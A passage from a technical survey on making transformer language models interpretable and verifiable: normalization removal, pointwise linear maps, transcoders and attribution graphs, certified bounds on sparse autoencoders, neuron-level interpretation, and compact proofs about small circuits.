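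LayerNorm bounds its output and therefore the scores, which limits how wrong the original model can be. Replacing the divisor with a constant removes this limit. For a verifier, this turns a difficult division into an affine map but loses the only bound that held for every input. Kanavalau and colleagues' version of GPT-2 XL without normalization had a loss of 2.65 on The Pile, so a fixed size target may prevent the extreme failures. They didn't test this directly, and they describe robustness to unusual inputs as an open question.

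### Findings about the altered model

Baroni and colleagues suggest using the altered models as stand-ins for the originals, but cautiously, because their internals are only similar. Heimersheim argues that since GPT-2 adapts so easily, freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. But GPT-2's adaptation only shows that a model can do the task without the division. The original might still use the division, as it does with the confidence neurons.

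The two models also treat the first token of a sequence differently. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of that token's vector grows from about 500 to 3,600, but in the altered model it stays between 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention also falls, from 55% to 45%. Findings about confidence or the first token are therefore unlikely to carry over to the original model. Other findings might, such as one about a head that copies names, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment on the original to know.

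Proofs don't carry over to the original model. To extend one, a verifier would have to bound the difference between the two models' outputs for every input in the set, which requires bounding the original's normalization layers.

There is little evidence on newer models. Baroni and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning data needed to remove normalization grows more slowly than the number of parameters, but they tested only GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Kanavalau and colleagues trained models with RMSNorm and SwiGLU, which are commonly combined in current models, but their models had at most 30 million parameters. Removing all but the final normalization raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. It also made text generation up to 1.18 times as fast, which gives developers a reason besides interpretability to try it. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 normalization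 layers from a GPT-2-sized model with sparsemax attention, as a step towards a circuit that a solver can check. This raised the loss by 0.009. No published work appears to remove normalization from a trained model with many billions of parameters.

### Designs without normalization

Developers can also leave normalization out from the start. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs. The points for each token formed a straight line, but the lines for all tokens together formed an S-shaped curve. They replaced the layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β, where α is a single learned number. Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each trained with DyT on 200 billion tokens, reached final losses within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm.

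DyT acts on each entry separately, so a component that writes only to the second entry can't change the first. A verifier only has to bound a one-variable curve with lines, and no output entry can differ from its offset by more than |γ|. The layer still isn't linear, so attribution isn't exact. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability study, used DyT because computing how every output of a block responds to every input would have taken too much computation with LayerNorm.

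Later results are less uniform. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with up to 3.78 billion parameters. In the smallest model, DyT lowered the loss by 27% with 1 million tokens of training data but raised it by 19% with 118 million. Two of six small Llama-style runs failed to train, but none failed when a GELU layer replaced SwiGLU. Verma trained every model on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far fewer than usual, and Zhu and colleagues had adjusted α's starting value for their Llama models. The two sets of results therefore don't directly conflict, but DyT evidently needs care with gated layers.

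In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for better curves. Their best, Derf, uses the error function and reached 82.8% accuracy on a standard image-classification task, compared with 82.5% for DyT and 82.3% for LayerNorm. A weaker candidate from the same search is more useful for exact methods. A straight line failed to train, but a line clipped to outputs between −1 and 1 reached 82.2%. This clipped line equals ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1, so a ReLU verifier can encode it exactly. Chen and colleagues tested it only on images, and it is unknown whether a large language model would train with it.

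## Rewriting a smooth model as a linear map at one input

Fixing a normalization layer's divisor at the value it takes on one input makes the layer linear without changing its output for that input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) applies the same idea to every nonlinear step of a language model. This gives one matrix per prompt token, and together the matrices reproduce the model's final vector almost to the last digit. Golden first described the models as "locally linear", but the published paper uses "pointwise" linear, which is more accurate because the matrices are exact for one prompt and not for nearby ones.

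### Building the map

The method starts from the fact that a ReLU network without biases outputs J(x)·x at an input x, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the input. Golden credits Sreyas Mohan and colleagues, who used this fact in 2019 to interpret image-denoising networks as linear filters that adapt to each image.

SiLU doesn't have this property. SiLU(2) is 1.7616, but the derivative there is 1.0908, and 2 × 1.0908 is 2.1816. Golden therefore writes each operation as A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input, and holds A(x) at its value for the chosen prompt:

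- RMSNorm divides by the recorded root mean square.
- Attention uses the recorded attention weights, so its output is a fixed weighted average of the values, which are linear in the input.
- SiLU(z) is z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid, and σ(z) stays fixed. In a gated layer, the gate's whole output stays fixed and only the ungated reading varies.

The other steps are already linear if the layers have no biases, as in many open-weight models. The final vector is then J₁⁺x₁ + … + J_k⁺x_k, where x₁ to x_k are the vectors for the prompt's tokens and J₁⁺ to J_k⁺ are matrices. Golden calls these matrices the "detached Jacobian", after a command that makes the software treat a quantity as constant when it computes derivatives. The command doesn't affect the model's output.

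RMSNorm divides the earlier vector (1, 7) by 5 to give (0.2, 1.4). Suppose a SwiGLU neuron's gate input is the second entry minus twice the first, which is 1, and its ungated value is the sum of the two entries, 1.6. The neuron's output is then SiLU(1) × 1.6 = 0.731 × 1.6 = 1.170. With the divisor fixed at 5 and the gate's output fixed at 0.731, the neuron becomes the linear function 0.146x₁ + 0.146x₂, which is also 1.170 at (1, 7).

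### What Golden found

Golden tested Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, up to Qwen 3 14B, and several others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. In 64-bit arithmetic, the matrices reproduced the output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, while the ordinary Jacobian had a far larger error. The small error confirms that the code froze the right terms. It isn't a discovery about language models, because the rewriting is an algebraic identity and the two sides can differ only by rounding.

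The structure of the matrices is more informative. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of terms, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a strength called its singular value. Golden measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give (100 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. The maximum for Llama's matrices is 3,072. For later tokens, Qwen's matrices had higher stable ranks than Llama's.

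Golden infers from the low stable rank that a few directions can approximate the whole computation. But a low stable rank doesn't guarantee this, because a weak term can still matter if the input points mostly along its direction.

To interpret the directions, Golden looked for the words nearest to each one in the model's vocabulary. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions matched "most" and "first". The input directions matched "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that had no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, the directions for early layers were unintelligible, but words about bridges and roads were clear by layer 25. Qwen 3 4B's weaker directions often matched words in other languages, such as the Chinese words for "vase" and "window" when the prompt was "The broken".

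Every new prompt requires new matrices. Computing them took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B. A less demanding method, which finds only the strongest direction for each token, handled just over 400 tokens on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

### Moving away from the input

SiLU alone is enough to test how far the exactness extends. At z = 2, the frozen map is 0.8808z and the tangent line is 1.0908z − 0.4200.

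| z | SiLU(z) | Frozen map | Tangent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7616 | 1.7616 | 1.7616 |
| 2.1 | 1.8709 | 1.8497 | 1.8707 |
| 4 | 3.928 | 3.523 | 3.943 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.881 | −1.511 |

The frozen map and the tangent both match SiLU exactly at 2, but at 2.1 the frozen map's error is about 95 times the tangent's. The derivative of z·σ(z) is σ(z) + z·σ′(z), and freezing σ keeps only the first term. At 2 the missing term is 0.21, so the frozen map underestimates how strongly SiLU responds to changes in its input. Far from 2, either line can be closer to SiLU, and the frozen map is exact again at zero.

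Freezing ReLU's multiplier drops nothing from the derivative, because the multiplier is constant on each side of zero. The frozen map is therefore the same as the tangent, and it is exact throughout a linear region. For SiLU, the frozen map isn't exact on any interval.

A linear map with a frozen attention pattern also leaves out part of the derivative. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) splits the derivative of attention into "transport", the effect of changes in the vectors being averaged, and "gating", the effect of changes in the attention weights. The frozen map keeps only transport. In the earlier example of two tokens with values 10 and 20, the output is 12.69. If the first token's score rises by 0.1 and the values stay the same, the output falls to 12.50, but the frozen map would still give 12.69.

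Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is very different even a short distance from the original input. He replies that this matters less for language models because their inputs are words, never the points between them. This reasonably addresses tiny changes to a token's vector, but replacing one word with another is a much larger change, and the matrices computed for the original prompt aren't exact for the new one either.

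### Different maps, same output

Only one affine formula can hold on a whole ReLU region, but many linear maps can reproduce a model's output exactly at a single input. For a one-token prompt, the matrix for Llama 3.2 3B has about 9.4 million entries, which must satisfy only 3,072 equations to reproduce the output vector.

Freezing a different factor can reverse a conclusion. In the example neuron, one could freeze the ungated reading at 1.6 and let the gate's input vary, with only σ(1) fixed, or average the two maps. The table also includes a map that uses none of the neuron's weights. The last column gives the output each map predicts for the neuron when x₁ is set to zero.

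| What varies | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Output at (1, 7) | Prediction at (0, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated reading, as in Golden's method | 0.146 | 0.146 | 1.170 | 1.023 |
| Gate's input | −0.468 | 0.234 | 1.170 | 1.638 |
| Half of each | −0.161 | 0.190 | 1.170 | 1.331 |
| Map made from the input and output alone | 0.023 | 0.164 | 1.170 | 1.146 |

The true output at (0, 7) is 1.609. Removing x₁ raises the output, but Golden's choice predicts a drop. Letting the gate's input vary gives a much better prediction here, though Golden's choice could be better for another neuron.

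The map in the last row multiplies the output by the input vector and divides by the input's squared length. This works for any function at any nonzero input, and the matrix always has rank 1. The map is exact but contains no information about how the function works, so exactness and low rank are not enough to make a map informative. Golden's matrices are more useful because they are built from the model's weights and internal values.

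### Frozen patterns and relevance propagation

Before Golden's work, Nelson Elhage and colleagues froze attention in 2021 to analyse small transformers that had attention but no feed-forward or normalization layers. With the attention pattern fixed, each head applies a fixed matrix to the vectors it moves between tokens. The model's output is then a sum over paths, such as one that passes through a single head or through one head and then another. The weights along each path show what information it carries. How the queries and keys produce the pattern has to be analysed separately. Golden presents the detached Jacobian as an extension of this method to complete modern models.

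Similar rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with a model's score and divides it among the components of each earlier layer. The shares should add up to the score. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that a common shortcut, multiplying each input by its true derivative, breaks this rule in attention and LayerNorm. In LayerNorm, the total is multiplied by ε/(variance + ε), which leaves almost nothing. The example neuron has the same problem with RMSNorm. Its derivatives are −0.501 and 0.0715, so the contributions at (1, 7) are −0.501 and 0.501, which add up to zero instead of 1.170.

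Ali and colleagues fixed this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants, using the same software command as Golden. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) notes that the resulting rules match the linearization that Elhage's group used. Golden's main addition is to compute full matrices for the whole output vector, which lets researchers study their rank and directions.

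LRP researchers disagree about how to assign credit for a product to its factors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares rules that freeze the attention weights with AttnLRP, which divides the credit equally between the factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the credits from equal division can depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, computing (2 × 3) × 4 gives the factors credits of 6, 6 and 12, while computing 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one factor to zero lowers the result by 24 in either order.

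You et al. also compared the two approaches on BERT, an older language model, by removing parts of film reviews and measuring the change in the model's output. Freezing the attention weights predicted these changes better than AttnLRP, especially in the middle and later layers. AttnLRP can do better in early layers, and it scores higher on tests that insert or delete words in order of importance, so the best rule depends on the researcher's question.

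### Which causal questions the map can answer

Frozen maps can sometimes predict the effect of an intervention better than true derivatives. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing predictions with the results of activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effect of that replacement from gradients. RelP instead uses coefficients from LRP rules that freeze normalization, attention weights and the nonlinear factor in GELU or SiLU. For gated layers, it takes half of each factor's effect, as in the third row of the table above.

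The evaluation of RelP used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to work out who received an object, with the two names swapped within each pair. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates correlated at 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP also did better in the other seven models tested, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters, but its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

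This is consistent with the SiLU example, because a tangent is the best line for very small changes, but patching can change a component's output a great deal. At z = −1, for instance, the frozen map's error is about half the tangent's. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also point to the noise in gradients that pass through many layers. Freezing the normalization scale probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate. A high correlation over 100 prompt pairs is evidence about similar prompts, but it doesn't bound the error on any particular one.

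True and modified derivatives are both in current use. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection for eight models, includes a version of the same tool for each kind of derivative. The tool estimates which words an internal vector is about to lead the model to produce. It averages its matrices, so it isn't designed to be exact for any single prompt.

Golden also used the detached Jacobian to steer models. He computed the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer, applied them to another prompt, and mixed the result into the model's own vector at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". The matrices are exact only for the phrase that produced them, and steering applies them to a different one, which weakens Golden's claim in a forum comment that steering works because they are exact. The three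 published examples show that the matrices carry some information about the bridge, but an approximate map could carry it too.

The case for the detached Jacobian rests on other advantages. It accounts for the entire output at one input. It also needs no training, whereas sparse autoencoders took substantial computation to train for Gemma 2 9B, and new ones must be trained for each new model. It describes the original model, unlike methods that retrain a model without LayerNorm or with bilinear layers.

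These advantages make the linear map well suited to studying how a model assembled a particular output. It can show how much each token contributed through the recorded attention weights and gates, and which layers added a given direction. It also gives the exact output the model would produce if the token vectors changed but every gate, attention weight and normalization scale stayed the same. A researcher can check this output by running the model with those quantities fixed.

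The frozen map can't explain why a head attended to one token over another, because the queries and keys enter it only through the recorded attention weights. It also can't show how the unmodified model would respond to a different word, since the gates and attention weights would change too. It adds nothing to a verification query, because it is guaranteed to match the model only at the input it was built for, where running the model already gives the answer.

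## Sparse replacement networks and their error

Interpretability researchers can also train a second network, built from ReLU or something close to it, to imitate part of a language model, and then study the second network. It has linear regions with an exact formula on each, whatever activation function the original uses. But those formulas describe the original only as closely as the second network imitates it.

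### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Verification wasn't the reason for this approach. Many neurons in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers looked for other units, called features, that would each have a single meaning. A sparse autoencoder takes a token's vector h and computes

SAE(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec,

where φ is an activation function and training sets the matrices and biases. The features are the entries of φ(W_enc h + b_enc). They far outnumber the entries of h, but training keeps most of them at zero on any given input while bringing SAE(h) close to h. Each active feature adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by its activation. Another language model usually writes a label for each feature after reading texts that activate it.

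A transcoder uses the same formula but learns to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders in 2024. A transcoder bypasses the very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, that must be accounted for when tracing how one autoencoder feature affects another.

Some replacement networks use ReLU for φ. Others use JumpReLU, which outputs z when z exceeds a learned threshold and 0 otherwise, or TopK, which keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. With all three, the replacement network is affine on each region where the same features stay active, and these regions have flat faces. With JumpReLU and TopK, the output can jump at a face.

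*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* lists transcoders that replace several kinds of smooth layer. GeGLU is a gated layer that uses GELU.

| Model | Original layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3,072 GELU neurons | 24,576 ReLU features |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 GeGLU neurons | 16,384 JumpReLU features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 SwiGLU neurons | 131,072 TopK features |

For example, suppose a transcoder with one ReLU feature replaces a layer with one GELU neuron. At z = 1, the neuron outputs 0.841 and the feature outputs 1, an error of 0.159. The largest error for any z is 0.17, at about z = ±0.75.

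### Attribution graphs and error terms

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all of a model's feed-forward layers at once with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for their 18-layer test model had 10 million features. With it in place, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Part of the mismatch comes from errors compounding, because each layer receives inputs that earlier errors have already changed.

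*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for transcoders in a 0.6-billion-parameter model. That figure comes from the paper's own test prompts, so it isn't directly comparable.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model". They hold the attention weights and normalization divisors at their recorded values and add the difference between the original layer's output and the transcoder's as an error term. The local model then reproduces the original model's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input.

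In the small example, a local model for the input z = 1 computes ReLU(z) − 0.159.

| z | GELU | ReLU alone | ReLU with error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 1 | 0.841 |
| 1.2 | 1.062 | 1.2 | 1.041 |
| 2 | 1.954 | 2 | 1.841 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.159 |

The correction still helps at 1.2, but the uncorrected ReLU is closer at 0 and 2. The local model has exact formulas on whole regions, but it matches the original model exactly only at a point.

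An attribution graph displays the local model's computation. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. Each edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the linear paths from source to target. Because the local model is linear between features, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input.

For example, the 18-layer model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output through features that promote the right initial in the right position. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the attention weights, which are held fixed in the graph.

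The error nodes leave a second gap, because they have no incoming edges. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the score of some word, with 0.7 coming from the features and 0.3 from the error term. A reader of the graph can see that the error term added 0.3 but can't trace that amount back to any token or earlier feature. These nodes contain whatever the transcoder failed to learn, which could include the step a safety researcher is looking for.

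The error is substantial in current open tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports that its transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70–80% of the variance in the layers' outputs. Its graphs have a replacement score of about 0.8, so roughly a fifth of the influence on the output, traced back through the graph, starts at error nodes. Pruning the graph also loses information. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and lose about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

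Even without error terms, matching outputs wouldn't prove that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed a feature's strength inside the original model and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. The actual and predicted effects generally had the same direction, with some deviations.

### δ-equivalence

An error term measures the imitation's error at one input, while Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff bound the error over a whole set of inputs in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call a transcoder TC δ-equivalent to a feed-forward layer MLP on a set H if, for every h in H, every entry of MLP(h) − TC(h) is at most δ in absolute value. For a sparse autoencoder, the condition applies to h − SAE(h). The ReLU feature above is 0.17-equivalent to the GELU neuron on any set.

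Checking this is an ordinary verification query about a "difference network", which feeds the same input to both networks and subtracts one output from the other. Bounding the two networks separately would ignore the fact that they share an input. For z between 0.5 and 1.5, GELU lies between 0.346 and 1.400 and ReLU between 0.5 and 1.5, so separate bounds show only that they differ by at most 1.154. A verifier that keeps the dependence on z can enclose GELU between 1.054z − 0.215 and 1.054z − 0.181. ReLU is exactly z on this interval, so most of the z cancels in the subtraction and the bound on the difference falls to 0.19, close to the true maximum of 0.17.

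This could take a lot of computation because the transcoder is wide, but the transcoder has only one nonlinear layer. If the input set is a box, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of each feature's input, and the verifier encloses each feature between two parallel lines. It can then multiply the two weight matrices and the slopes together before propagating the set. For GPT-2 the result is a 768 × 768 matrix, so the verifier never tracks a set in 24,576 dimensions. Ladner and Althoff used Lean to check the steps they added to the verifier.

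Searching for the smallest δ that the verifier can prove gives an upper bound on the true gap between the original and replacement networks. A gradient-based search for the input where the two differ most gives a lower bound. If both bounds are high, the replacement network is inaccurate. If only the upper bound is high, the verifier may be too loose.

### How stable the leading features are

Ladner and Althoff took sentences from Wikipedia and in each one picked a word with many dictionary senses. They reworded the text before that word in three ways: replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all content words with synonyms, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. The resulting vectors for the chosen word define one input box per sentence and layer.

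They then searched each box for the point where the 20 strongest features changed most. The table gives the overlap with the original 20, averaged over layers. Overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so 0.79 means that about 18 of the 20 remain and 0.13 means about 5.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
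| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

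Features changed in all five model families, even with a single synonym. But the search can pick any point in the box, including points that don't correspond to any sentence. The paper's main example is a question about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and four of the top eight features in Gemma 2 2B concern biology. A box that allows changes such as "someone" to "somebody" contains a point where all four drop out of the top eight. The sentence with "somebody" may not have that effect, so the table probably overstates how much ordinary rewording changes the features.

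Stable features wouldn't be enough either, because a broken autoencoder with large biases could keep the same features active on every input and get a perfect overlap of 1. So the overlap has to be read together with δ.

### Certified gaps and retraining

On GPT-2, the verifier proved a gap below 1 for the typical sentence at layer 1 of the autoencoder. In later layers, both the certified bound and the lower bound from the search grow, so loose verification alone can't explain the increase. Some of it may reflect scale rather than worse imitation, because δ is an absolute number and the vectors inside a transformer tend to get longer with depth. The gap is generally larger for transcoders, which have to reproduce a nonlinear layer, than for autoencoders, which only have to reproduce their input.

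The other families follow the same pattern, but their bounds are looser because JumpReLU and TopK are discontinuous. At layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the median gap lies between 0.055 and 0.225 for one synonym substitution, and between 0.187 and 1.935 for rephrased sentences. For the rephrased sentences, 131,037 of the 131,072 features might or might not be among the 32 that TopK keeps. The certified gaps reported for Gemma, Llama and Qwen are all for autoencoders. The verifier didn't have to bound a gated layer to obtain them, so they aren't evidence that it can do so tightly.

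Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the error set that the verifier computes. This cut the certified gap by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also averaged 14 active features instead of 74, but it reconstructed the unaltered sentences slightly less well.

The remaining gap is large. In an experiment that varied the penalty's strength, the median certified gap at the default setting was about 50. The boxes had a median radius of 0.69, so the proven limit on the autoencoder's error was roughly 70 times the farthest that any entry could move from the centre of a typical box. Retraining also doesn't help on every set. With a radius of 0.1 for every box, it lowered the median certified gap from 320 to 95, but with a radius of 0.01 it raised the gap from 11 to 30.

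After retraining, only 2 to 3 of the original top 20 features were provably stable. The verifier computes a range for each feature's input and certifies that a feature stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach the bottom of its range. This test is pessimistic because it allows all the competing features to reach their maximum at once, which may be impossible for a real input.

Ladner and Althoff's other explanation is that the language model itself isn't robust. GPT-2 changes its predicted next token for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and an accurate replacement network should reflect such changes. This is a reasonable explanation for unstable features, but it doesn't explain a large δ, because δ compares the replacement network with the model on the same vector. If the model's vector changes, a faithful autoencoder's output should change with it. The 21% figure also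 doesn't show how many of the feature changes are legitimate, because a model can keep its prediction while its internal vectors change, and the stability test covers the whole box as well as the actual paraphrases.

All these guarantees apply to one layer at a time. The boxes come from recorded samples, so a new paraphrase could produce a vector outside them. A proof about the whole model would need to bound every vector that a set of prompts could produce at each layer, but the bounds from current verifiers often become too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block on its own box and then proving that its outputs fit inside the next block's box. Their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about 5 at layer 6 of GPT-2. Even if the outputs did fit, a replacement network could match the model closely on average text and have no feature for some rare, dangerous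 behaviour.

### Returning to the model's own neurons

Interpreting the original neurons avoids imitation error. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer produces one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the token's vector. For any input and any activation function, the layer's output is the sum of these contributions plus any constant bias, so no error term is needed. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons because the neurons seemed impossible to label.

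In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up too soon. He splits each neuron into two halves, its positive activations and its negative ones. In preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

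*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases, which connects the seemingly unrelated prompts. An existing automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

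Small groups of neurons can also account for some behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They ranked neurons by estimated importance, kept the most important ones, and set the others to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. They froze the attention weights, gates and normalization divisors to compute the ranking, but ran the final test on the original model.

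Only the full sum is exact, so choosing a subset makes the result approximate again. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is far too many for a person to read even if every one has a clear label.

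The neuron descriptions are also empirical. Tigges and colleagues found that another model could use their descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When they switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. These results are good evidence for the descriptions but leave room for exceptions. A verifier can bound a neuron's activation over a set of vectors, but it can't prove that the neuron "detects Colorado" unless someone first defines that phrase mathematically.

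Labels for autoencoder features have the same weakness. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) notes that interpretability was supposed to help predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A label tested only on familiar text may fail there. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

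Returning to neurons also loses the piecewise linearity of replacement networks. For a current model with SwiGLU layers, a verifier would again have to bound a curved activation function and a product for every neuron.

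## Proofs about circuits

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one task. Unlike most neuron labels, claims about a circuit can be precise enough to prove. For example, one might claim that the circuit answers correctly on at least 90% of inputs, or that its output never differs from the full model's by more than a given amount. Some methods for proving such claims don't depend on ReLU.

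### Compact proofs

On a task with finitely many inputs, running a model on every input proves how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the model works.

They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head and no feed-forward layer, normalization or biases. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%. The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight relative to the others by about 3.4.

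Each proof combines a program with a theorem. The program computes a number from a model's weights, and the theorem guarantees that, for any weights, this number is a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. If the explanation behind the program is wrong, the bound will be low but still valid. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

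Running all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Suppose the input is 7, 12, 40, 5, where the last number supplies the query. The model's score for a wrong answer minus its score for 40 is a weighted average with one term per number, plus a constant that depends on the last number. Multiplying by the softmax's positive denominator, as in Ataei's analysis of heads with a fixed query, turns this into a sum with the same sign:

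T(7) + T(12) + T(40) + T(5).

The corresponding sums for 7, 7, 40, 5 and 12, 12, 40, 5 average to exactly the sum for the original sequence. If the model scores 40 above the wrong answer on both of those sequences, it must also do so on the original. The order of the numbers slightly affects the model, so the proof assumes the worst order.

Even shorter proofs examine only pairs of numbers and assume the worst about how the pairs combine, which can make the bound very loose. If one part of a score is y and another is −y, with y between 0 and 10, their sum is always 0, but minimizing each part separately gives a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average of one part into the other before minimizing, which raised the certified accuracy of one proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

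The table shows averages over the 151 models. The last column gives the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes is correct. For the exhaustive proof, these are the 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ sequences.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
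| Sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Pairs, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper error bound | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

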